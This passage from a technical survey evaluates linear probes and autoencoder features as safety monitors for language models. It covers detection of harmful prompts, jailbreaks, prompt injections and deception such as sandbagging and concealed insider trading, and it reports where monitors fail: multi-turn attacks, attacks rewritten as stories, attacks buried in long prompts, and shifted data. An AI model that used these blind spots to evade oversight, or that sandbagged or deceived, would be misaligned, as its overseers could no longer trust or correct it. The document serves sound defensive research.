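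The practical results are better than the theorem. Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 99.6% of test prompts when fine-tuned from the SAILS basis, and to 92.4% when fine-tuned the same way from the usual starting point. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 96.8% and 87.6%. Amplifying the selected features also made replies up to 32% less toxic, so at least some of the features affect behaviour. But none of the main baselines starts from a basis of labelled differences in means, so we can't tell from these results whether the autoencoder was responsible for the improvement. Some of Wang and colleagues' example features, such as "Governance and ethics in research", also look more like topics than safety behaviours.

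A different autoencoder for the same model could also give SAILS a different basis. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) notes that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can produce very different features with similar reconstruction error. SAILS is most attractive when a good autoencoder already exists and nobody knows which concepts to label.

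### How the methods rank in practice

The largest direct comparison is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. Each method got 144 training examples per concept. The benchmark measures detection by AUROC on new texts and steering by a language-model judge, which rates whether the reply contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. These are the averages over four layers:

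| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 | – |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first three methods are statistically tied on detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The difference in means steers more than twice as well as the probe, as we would expect from the distinction between reading and describing. That distinction may not be the only cause, since the formula Wu, Arora and colleagues give for the probe has no offset. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector for both tasks by including the model's text predictions in the objective, but it still steers much less well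 than prompting the model.

Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled data raised its AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. This result is a reason for caution about SAILS, which also selects features by how their activity differs between labelled groups.

A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914 on detection, so much of what the methods detected was probably vocabulary. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which often concern particular words. The methods could rank differently on concepts such as deception or harmful intent.

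*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) compared regression methods on properties closer to safety. At detecting hallucinated answers from the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate, linear regression 92.0% and a nonlinear method 91.6%. The order reversed when the directions learned from question answering were applied to hallucinations in general, with the nonlinear method at 82.0%, linear regression at 78.6% and logistic regression at 71.0%. Logistic regression's F1 score was only 0.24, compared with 0.62 for linear regression. Together, the accuracies and F1 scores imply that logistic regression caught less than a third as many hallucinations as linear regression. A poor direction or a poor threshold could cause this, and accuracy and F1 can't distinguish the two.

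## Testing on held-out and shifted data

In Beaglehole and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression was the most accurate method on data similar to its training data but the least accurate on hallucinations in general. Such reversals are common, so a test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test data differ from the training data.

### From random splits to real traffic

Four kinds of test are in common use. They become stricter down the table, because fewer shortcuts keep working:

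| Test | What the probe has not seen | Shortcuts that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual texts | Anything that separates the sources, such as format or length |
| Split by topic or source | One topic, language or author | Anything the whole dataset shares, such as a prompt template |
| New dataset | Other people's texts, formats and labelling rules | Habits that several datasets have in common |
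| Real traffic | The actual mix of requests | Only those that also work in deployment |

Random splits are standard for testing detectors of malicious prompts, and *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much they overstate performance. Fomin used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including ordinary instructions, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email). In five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the shuffled data and tests on the rest, a logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUROC was 0.912. The drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165 across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

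Part of the reason is that 11 of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained to identify the source of each prompt was right 89% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features. Single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. The official test sets, where AUROC was 0.997, didn't reveal the problem because they come from the same sources as the training data.

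The AUROC of 0.912 may be slightly too low, because it pools scores from a different probe for each held-out dataset as if they were comparable, although each probe has its own offset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) instead compares each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts and reports the datasets separately, which can reveal failures that an average hides. When a sentence asking Llama to read the message carefully was added, the AUROC rose on two datasets but fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on a third, and the average hardly changed. Asking the model to classify the message helped more consistently, by up to about 0.04 on average. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" in two of the three models, so the gain seems to come from preparing the model to classify, whatever the categories.

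A split by topic can be nearly as weak a test as a random split. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest and false answers about geography perfectly separated the two in science and history. But the prompts asking for lies used the same template in all three topics, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A better test would elicit the lies in a different way.

Several answers to the same question should stay on one side of the train/test split, just as matched pairs should, and Tillman and Mossing kept them together. They also tested probes trained on English text on other languages, and probes trained on one conversation format on another. Some probes did better on the shifted data than on the original data because the two test sets differed in difficulty. Training a second probe on the shifted data therefore helps, because it shows how well a linear probe could do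 there.

Real traffic is the most relevant test, but it mostly measures false alarms, since nearly all of it is harmless and the few attacks have no labels. Kramár and colleagues trained on anonymised traffic from one Google product and used traffic from another for validation and testing. They used only non-coding traffic for validation and only coding traffic for testing, so that they could not tune the threshold on the kind of data they would test. Their attacks came from security experts and language models.

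### Baselines and control tasks

A probe's score should be compared with a simpler method's score on the same split. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every prompt in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, ends with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, almost never do. A classifier that checks only for closing punctuation separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting anything.

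*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used a broader text-only baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that counts words and short word sequences. On random splits of common safety datasets, the classifier was 84–100% accurate and usually above 95%, while the paper's probes were above 98%. These datasets are easy to separate by wording alone, but the baseline cannot show whether the probes also relied on wording. To test this, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread".

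With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes still flagged 79% of the cleaned, harmless prompts from both AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. After GPT-4o rephrased these cleaned prompts, the probes flagged only 4% and 2%, respectively. The full stop can't be the only cause of the false positives, because HarmBench prompts don't end in one. The probes must have relied largely on how the requests were phrased.

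Wang, Wei and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Their training data contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so the probe could separate the two by phrasing alone. Von Klinski and colleagues, and Devbunova, largely removed similar shortcuts by adding training examples in which the shortcut didn't predict the label.

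Asking the model itself is a baseline that takes the meaning of the text into account. Wang, Wei and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B directly, and the models correctly classified 96.5–100% of prompts in four datasets. Tillman and Mossing found this baseline hard to beat with little training data, but probes outperformed it with more. Probes were also much better at recognising the model's own factual errors. Asking the model takes extra computation, so a probe can be useful even if it performs slightly worse.

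Shuffled labels test whether a result could be luck. You assign the labels at random, repeat the whole fitting procedure, and see how often the held-out AUROC is as high as the real one. For one fixed probe, the spread to expect by chance depends on the numbers of positive and negative test examples, n₁ and n₀:

```
standard deviation of AUROC with random labels = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

10 positives, 10 negatives:    √(21/1,200)    ≈ 0.13
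100 positives, 100 negatives:  √(201/120,000) ≈ 0.04
```

With 20 test examples, an AUROC of 0.75 is within two standard deviations of the 0.5 expected from guessing. A check that repeats the procedure with shuffled labels must also repeat any choice of layer. If that choice used the test data, the probes trained on shuffled labels will also score above 0.5 on average, which reveals the mistake.

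A probe that reads full stops would pass this test easily, because the full stops really do predict the labels. Control tasks are designed to measure what a probe can achieve without the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can only learn this by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

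| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate, but it can memorise nearly arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

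*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, and the best possible method is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the answers.

For safety data, the most useful control randomises labels but leaves a suspected shortcut predictive. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls on probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. Copying succeeds more often for early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each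 position. Probes trained on the real labels had an average AUROC 0.284 above the second control in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 above it in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information beyond position.

The same method works with source datasets in place of positions. If every source is entirely harmful or entirely harmless, shuffling labels within each source changes nothing, so the selectivity is zero. Zero is correct because such data cannot show whether a probe detects harm or identifies the source.

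### Deception probes on unfamiliar deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on facts stated after honest and dishonest instructions. It seemed to generalise well, with AUROCs above 0.96 on much more realistic cases, including sandbagging and concealed insider trading, but it also flagged some completely honest replies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used the same instructions to train a probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception datasets. They excluded the last five tokens of each training statement, so the probe was trained on openings such as "The blue whale is the...", which don't yet show whether the statement is true.

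The average AUROC was only 0.689. The probe was nearly perfect on a game in which the model had to convince someone of a lie (0.984), close to chance on sandbagging (0.518), and worse than chance on prompts that pressured the model to lie about known facts (0.374). In one of these prompts, the model had to act as a Boeing spokesperson and answer whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to departures from the model's assigned role, which in this case called for a lie.

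They then trained probes with other instructions, including 16 pairs that each described a specific type of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or concealment:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 | In advance |
| Best single probe | 0.721 | By its score on 150 examples from three of the datasets |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset | 0.797 | By its score on that test dataset |

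A better universal probe gains 0.032, while matching the probe to the dataset gains 0.108. The second gain is partly inflated, because picking the highest of 16 scores tends to favor lucky results. To check, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the matching does reflect real differences. It is harder to know in advance which type a deployed model will show. On synthetic data for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

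Even perfectly matched probes perform far below what a linear probe can achieve on these datasets. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The splits were random, so part of that performance probably comes from shortcuts within each dataset, and the achievable AUROC for detecting deception itself may be lower.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They take this as evidence that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but the result would look much the same if the probes detected the instruction itself. Although the instructions clearly matter a great deal, the percentages also depend on how varied the options were. The instructions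 covered very different behaviours, whereas the sets of facts were all fairly similar and there were only three layers.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe fails on new data because the information is missing or because fitting picks the wrong direction. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe on role-play data and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 on confirming an insider trade, 0.706 on reporting one, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

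They then found the training data's 100 largest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A probe trained on the test datasets within these 100 dimensions had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the information was there. Next they looked for a better subset of components by a greedy search:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component, train a probe on the role-play data using only the selected ones, and measure its AUROC on the new dataset.
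3. Keep the component that helps most, and stop when none adds more than 0.001.

Yoo and Skapars used four-fifths of each test dataset for the search and measured the final AUROC on the other fifth. On average, the search chose 8 components for confirming a trade, 15 for reporting one and 14 for sandbagging, and these nearly closed the gap to the probes trained on the new data. A small example shows how removing information can help:

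```
role-play data: deception coordinate, gap 1; tone coordinate, gap 3
new data:       deception coordinate, gap 1; tone coordinate, gap 0
(spread within each group: 1 in both coordinates, independent)

                      role-play AUROC    new-data AUROC
w = (1, 3)                 0.99               0.59
w = (1, 0)                 0.76               0.76
```

The first probe is best for the role-play data, and those data give no sign that tone will stop being useful. The greedy search avoids this problem by using the new dataset's labels, so its result is an upper bound that no one could reach without those labels.

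Simple rules did not find the right components. Choosing the same number of components by largest variance worked only for confirming a trade, which was already easy. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full activations. The only method that helped without labels from the new data was to have a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, describe the difference between them, and rate how likely that difference was to generalise.

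| Components used | Reporting a trade | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 14–15 chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The improvement on insider trading is large, but 0.662 is still too low for a useful sandbagging monitor. For now, it seems safer to train on several kinds of deception than to rely on one to find a good subspace.

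### False alarms and base rates

AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which nobody would use. A monitor for ordinary traffic must raise very few false alarms, and the part of the curve with a false-alarm rate of up to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Two detectors can therefore differ greatly in this region and have almost the same AUROC.

Llorente-Saguer shows how much this matters in practice. The study fitted directions for harmful intent in 12 small models, using 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The first probe below directly maximises a smooth approximation of the AUROC, and the other three detectors are publicly available safety classifiers:

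| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Optimised probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two probes differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by 9 percentage points in the share of harmful prompts they catch. ShieldGemma misses about 70% of harmful prompts at this threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.939.

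Even the 1% false-alarm rate is high when harm is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful:

```
100,000 requests: 100 harmful, 99,900 harmless
false alarms at 1%: 999

optimised probe: 79.7 caught, 79.7 / (79.7 + 999) ≈ 7% of alarms are right
ShieldGemma:     30.4 caught, 30.4 / (30.4 + 999) ≈ 3% of alarms are right
```

Catching every harmful request at the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 9%, because almost all the alarms come from the 99,900 harmless requests. For half of the optimised probe's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% while it still caught 79.7% of harmful requests.

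A rate that low is hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate above 0.08% takes around 3,750 examples with no false alarms. Llorente-Saguer's test data contain 750 harmless prompts. The threshold for 1% false alarms therefore depends on the seven or eight that score highest, and another sample could give a noticeably different detection rate.

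The reported rates may also be optimistic for deployment. More than half of the harmful test prompts come from AdvBench and two-thirds of the harmless ones from Alpaca, the same datasets that supplied the training prompts. The thresholds also come from the test data, whereas a deployed monitor needs a threshold chosen beforehand. Its false-alarm rate will then change if the traffic does.

A second check can make a low precision acceptable. Suppose the optimised probe passes its alarms to a language model that recognises 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

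```
harmful requests confirmed:  79.7 × 0.9 ≈ 72
harmless requests confirmed: 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10
share of confirmed alarms that are right: 72/82 ≈ 88%
```

The language model processes only about 1% of the traffic. This calculation is optimistic, because the language model is probably more likely to misclassify requests that the probe also misclassifies. Kramár and colleagues tested such a cascade with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to the language model. With about 8% of requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

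### Shifts that break a working probe

A fixed threshold can fail even when the direction is still useful. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one set of harmful prompts, then applied them unchanged to other datasets. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
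| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The second probe misses more than 90% of HarmBench. This seems to conflict with the result for Llorente-Saguer's directions, which separated HarmBench from Alpaca with an average AUROC of 0.961, also without training on HarmBench. The results may differ because one is an accuracy and the other an AUROC. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy is the share that scores above the threshold. If a change of format lowered every score by the same amount, accuracy could fall almost to zero while the AUROC stayed high. In that case, a new threshold would be enough to correct the probe.

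The training data are another likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, so a probe could learn to classify questions as harmful and instructions as safe. In that case the direction itself is wrong and the probe needs different data. Reporting the AUROC with the accuracy at the original threshold would distinguish the two cases.

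False positives also rise on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process.

The Gemini probes show which shifts matter for a cyberattack monitor. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The linear probe in the table averages its scores over all tokens. The selected probe is the nonlinear one that takes a maximum over short windows.

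| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
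| Harmless questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The linear probe looks acceptable on short prompts but misses almost every attack in a very long one. Averaging explains why. Suppose an attack takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens:

```
attack tokens score +10, all other tokens score −1
mean = (100 × 10 − 899,900) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999
```

The attack barely changes the mean. Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe trained in the same way but scored by the maximum of a moving average. It missed only 1.7% of attacks in very long prompts, so the linear map could still recognise the attacks, and the failure came from how the probe combined its scores. But the new version also flagged 13.6% of ordinary very long prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, since a long text has many places where a high score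 can occur by chance.

Training on long prompts also works. A nonlinear probe trained this way had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe, but took 22 times as much compute to train. No method was best on every kind of data, and even the selected probe missed over 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. Reducing errors under one shift does not necessarily reduce them under another, so the test set should include every kind of input the monitor is likely to receive, with a separate result for each.

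### From 8 billion parameters to larger models

Much of this evidence comes from models with about 8 billion parameters, which are cheap to run and have openly available activations. Larger models probably also lose accuracy on new datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues found this loss in models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better. Their ForbiddenQuestions probe for Llama 3.1 70B recognised only 0.5% of HarmBench. Kramár and colleagues saw large failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, under some shifts.

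Tillman and Mossing's results for a version of GPT-4o are more encouraging. Probes that read the activations after a question about the property usually transferred at least as well as ordinary probes across languages and conversation formats. However, these shifts were milder than a change from role-play to sandbagging, and the tests covered only harassment and violence.

Specific numbers carry over to other models much less well. On sandbagging, the same honest and dishonest instructions gave an AUROC above 0.96 in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work but 0.518 with Gemma 2 9B. Each model wrote its own replies, so both the activations and the deception differed. Yoo and Skapars' 8 to 15 components come from one layer of one 8-billion-parameter model, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. Llorente-Saguer's main results come from models with at most 1.3 billion parameters,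 though in one model family the AUROC stayed at 0.98 to 0.99 up to 9 billion parameters.

Larger models may represent harm or deception more clearly, which would help a probe, but they may also deceive in ways that small models can't and that existing datasets don't contain. A good score on an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore a reason to try the method on a larger one, but the probe, its threshold and its false-alarm rate all need testing again on that model. Holding out one dataset at a time is a sensible first test because it requires no new data.

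## Testing reconstruction

Researchers use reconstruction to check how much of the activation the scores preserve, which held-out AUROC doesn't measure. This matters if someone treats five scores as a summary of the model's state. Researchers use "reconstruction" to mean four different calculations, and a map can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four calculations with one name

The concept scores for an activation h are s = Wh + b, and ĥ is the activation rebuilt from those scores. The labels are y, and a bar denotes an average. The difference between the two classes' average activations is δ, and δ̂ is the same difference computed from the rebuilt activations.

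```
label R²                 = 1 − Σ‖y − s‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²
variance explained       = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²
class difference rebuilt = 1 − ‖δ − δ̂‖² / ‖δ‖²
loss recovery            = (L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)
```

Label R² compares the scores with the labels, without reconstructing the activations. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average label. Variance explained covers the whole activation, including parts unrelated to safety. Many papers report the unexplained variance, which is 1 minus this figure. The third formula ignores variation within the classes and measures only whether the reconstructed harmful and harmless activations differ as the originals do.

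Loss recovery tests the model's behaviour. You replace the activation with its rebuilt version, let the later layers run, and measure the loss L, the model's error in predicting the next token. Barez and colleagues list three possible baselines for L_ablated: replacing the activation with zeros, with the average activation, or with random noise that matches the layer's statistics. The choice can change the result a good deal. For example:

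```
original loss 2, rebuilt 3, average activation 6, zeros 12

against zeros:   (3 − 12) / (2 − 12) = 0.90
against average: (3 − 6) / (2 − 6)   = 0.75
```

Zeros are often far from any normal activation, so a rebuilt activation can easily give a lower loss than they do. Recovery also has no lower limit. If the rebuilt activation gave a loss of 7, recovery against the average would be −0.25.

Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal predictions, since improvements on some tokens can cancel errors on others. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also has a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives this score as 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the divergence between the original predictions and those made from the rebuilt activations, and the denominator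 is the divergence between the original predictions and those made with the activations set to zero. The score drops below 1 whenever the predictions change, even if the average loss stays the same.

### Fitting the decoder

All the formulas except label R² need a decoder that turns scores back into activations. For an affine map, the natural choice is another affine map, fitted by least squares:

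```
minimise over A and c: Σ‖h − As − c‖²

A = CWᵀ(WCWᵀ)⁻¹
c = h̄ − As̄
```

C is the covariance of the activations, and A is the matrix of patterns that Haufe and colleagues derived, so finding the patterns and fitting the best linear decoder are the same calculation. The procedure is short:

1. Fit W and b, then leave them fixed.
2. Collect activations from the kind of text the claim is about. They need no labels, so there can be many more of them than in the training set.
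3. Compute A and c. If two scores nearly duplicate each other, add a small ridge penalty, because WCWᵀ is then hard to invert.
4. Calculate the reconstruction figures on other held-out text.

Some code skips this procedure and uses the transpose of W as the decoder. This works for principal components, and *SAEBench* builds its baseline this way, with the average activation as the offset. It generally fails for probe weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared weights with patterns for 150 probes in two models. The patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference in means, but their median cosine with the weights was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For these probes, a transposed decoder would typically point more than 70 degrees away from the best one.

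With a fitted decoder, reconstruction figures other than label R² measure the subspace as a whole and provide no evidence that the score called "deception" measures deception. If you replace five named scores with five mixtures of them, s′ = Ms, where M is any invertible matrix, the best decoder changes from A to AM⁻¹ and the rebuilt activations stay exactly the same.

Training W and A together to reduce reconstruction error would not help with this, because the best linear solution spans the largest principal components. The map would move towards whatever varies most in the text and away from the labelled properties.

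### The two-coordinate example

In the example used for fitting, δ is (2, 2), C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and the discriminant weights are w = (2, 0.5). The total variance is 2 + 5 = 7.

```
Cw = (4.5, 4.5), w·Cw = 11.25
decoder: Cw / (w·Cw) = (0.4, 0.4)

variance explained: (‖Cw‖² / w·Cw) / 7 = 3.6/7 ≈ 51%
class difference: 5 × (0.4, 0.4) = (2, 2)
```

Reconstruction from the score loses nearly half the variance but recovers the difference between the classes exactly. The first principal component is about (0.29, 0.96), so it lies mostly along the second coordinate, where both classes are widely spread.

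| Score | Label R² | Variance explained | Class difference after rebuilding | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | 0.56 | 51% | (2, 2), 100% | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.44 | 71% | (1.33, 2.67), 89% | 0.90 |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 76% | (0.72, 2.39), 78% | 0.82 |

Variance explained ranks the three scores in the opposite order to the other measures. A random direction explains 57% of the variance on average, more than the discriminant, although its average AUROC is only 0.79 even when we choose its sign to suit the labels. Choosing a safety score by variance explained would therefore favour a random direction over the best classifier. Using w itself in place of the fitted decoder would lower the variance explained by the discriminant from 51% to 38%.

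In the first row, the R² of 0.56 is the highest any linear score can reach on this data, even though the AUROC is 0.94. This is because the labels are exactly 0 or 1, while any score also varies within each group. R² is more useful for graded labels, such as a severity rating.

The reconstruction matches the class difference perfectly on the data used for fitting because the pattern of a discriminant score fitted without a penalty is always a multiple of δ. This would happen even if the labels were random, so the test is informative only on held-out data. A poor match there means that the fitted difference was partly noise or that the new examples differ in another way.

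### Five scores out of thousands of dimensions

A small safety subspace normally explains little of the variance in a real model's activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination, reports that keeping 95% of the variance took between 97 and 184 principal components, depending on the model and the split of the data. Principal components keep the most variance for their number, so no map with five scores and a linear decoder could come close on such data. Low variance explained isn't a reason to distrust a monitor, but it does mean that the scores can't be treated as a nearly complete description of the activation.

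A high figure is harder to interpret. It may mean that the scores follow broad features of the text, such as its language or length, which account for much of the variance. It may also reflect the makeup of the dataset. If the two groups in the example were ten times as far apart, the same discriminant score would explain 98% of the variance instead of 51%, because nearly all the variation would be between the groups. A dataset of only blatantly harmful and blatantly harmless prompts could produce a high figure in the same way, and the figure would fall on ordinary traffic.

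Class differences can also be misleading. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for six properties, including evaluation awareness. A single principal component explained 68% to 96% of these six vectors, depending on the model. According to the paper, this component mostly reflects that the prompt had been modified, as it was in all six comparisons. One direction could therefore reconstruct most of each class difference without representing any of the named properties. The paper's trained probes had nearly perpendicular weights (cosines of at most 0.15 in the largest model), but this is only modest evidence that the model represents six separate properties, because probe weights also depend on the covariance of the activations.

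Two baselines make a figure for variance explained readable. The largest principal components, in the same number as the scores, give the highest value that any linear map of that size could reach on the data used to compute them. Random directions show what a map gets without measuring anything in particular. They need a fitted decoder just as the real map does, since otherwise the comparison is far too easy:

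```
4,096 coordinates, all variance spread evenly over 15 dimensions
5 random scores, perpendicular rows of length one

transpose as decoder: 5/4,096 ≈ 0.1% on average
fitted decoder:       5/15    ≈ 33%
```

In this example, a safety map that explained 30% of the variation would beat the first baseline by a factor of about 250 but do worse than the second. The example is only slightly artificial, since Reblitz-Richardson found that about 15 dimensions contained nearly all the variation at one token of OLMo-3.

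Label R² also needs a random baseline. Rocchi and colleagues predicted concept scores from the features of sparse autoencoders in image networks. For ResNet-50 on photos of birds, a trained autoencoder reached an R² of 0.96 and a randomly initialised one reached 0.85. They also measured coverage, the share of the labelled concept directions that nonnegative combinations of the autoencoder's directions could rebuild. The random autoencoder had higher coverage, 0.65 against 0.25 for the trained one. They attribute this to random directions being spread widely, so that combinations of them reach more of the space.

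A map that reconstructs activations clearly better than random directions may still have found the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) with artificial activations. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly always the most common ones. Safety-relevant properties are often rare in ordinary text, so an autoencoder could miss them and still reconstruct activations almost as well.

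Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while forcing each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training, and did about as well on interpretability and editing. The constraint still allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so the baseline isn't purely random. Even so, the result shows that explaining 85% of the variance is much weaker evidence of meaningful directions than it appears.

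### Putting the rebuilt activation back into the model

A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still fail to preserve its behaviour. Activations vary very little along the refusal directions that Reblitz-Richardson measured, so a reconstruction from the top principal components could have almost no squared error and lose refusal altogether. Loss on general text might barely increase, since most next-token predictions have nothing to do with refusing.

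A reconstruction from five safety scores has the opposite problem. It discards most of what the model needs to write sentences, so general loss recovery will almost certainly be poor. A fairer test replaces the loss with a measure of the behaviour the scores are about, and that measure should include both classes. Suppose we replace the activation at the last token of each prompt:

| Activation | Refusals, harmful prompts | Refusals, harmless prompts | Gap |
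|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
| Rebuilt from scores | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Average activation | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Recovery is (95 − 40)/(98 − 40) ≈ 0.95 on harmful prompts alone, but only 35/96 ≈ 0.36 for the gap, because the model now refuses most harmless requests too.

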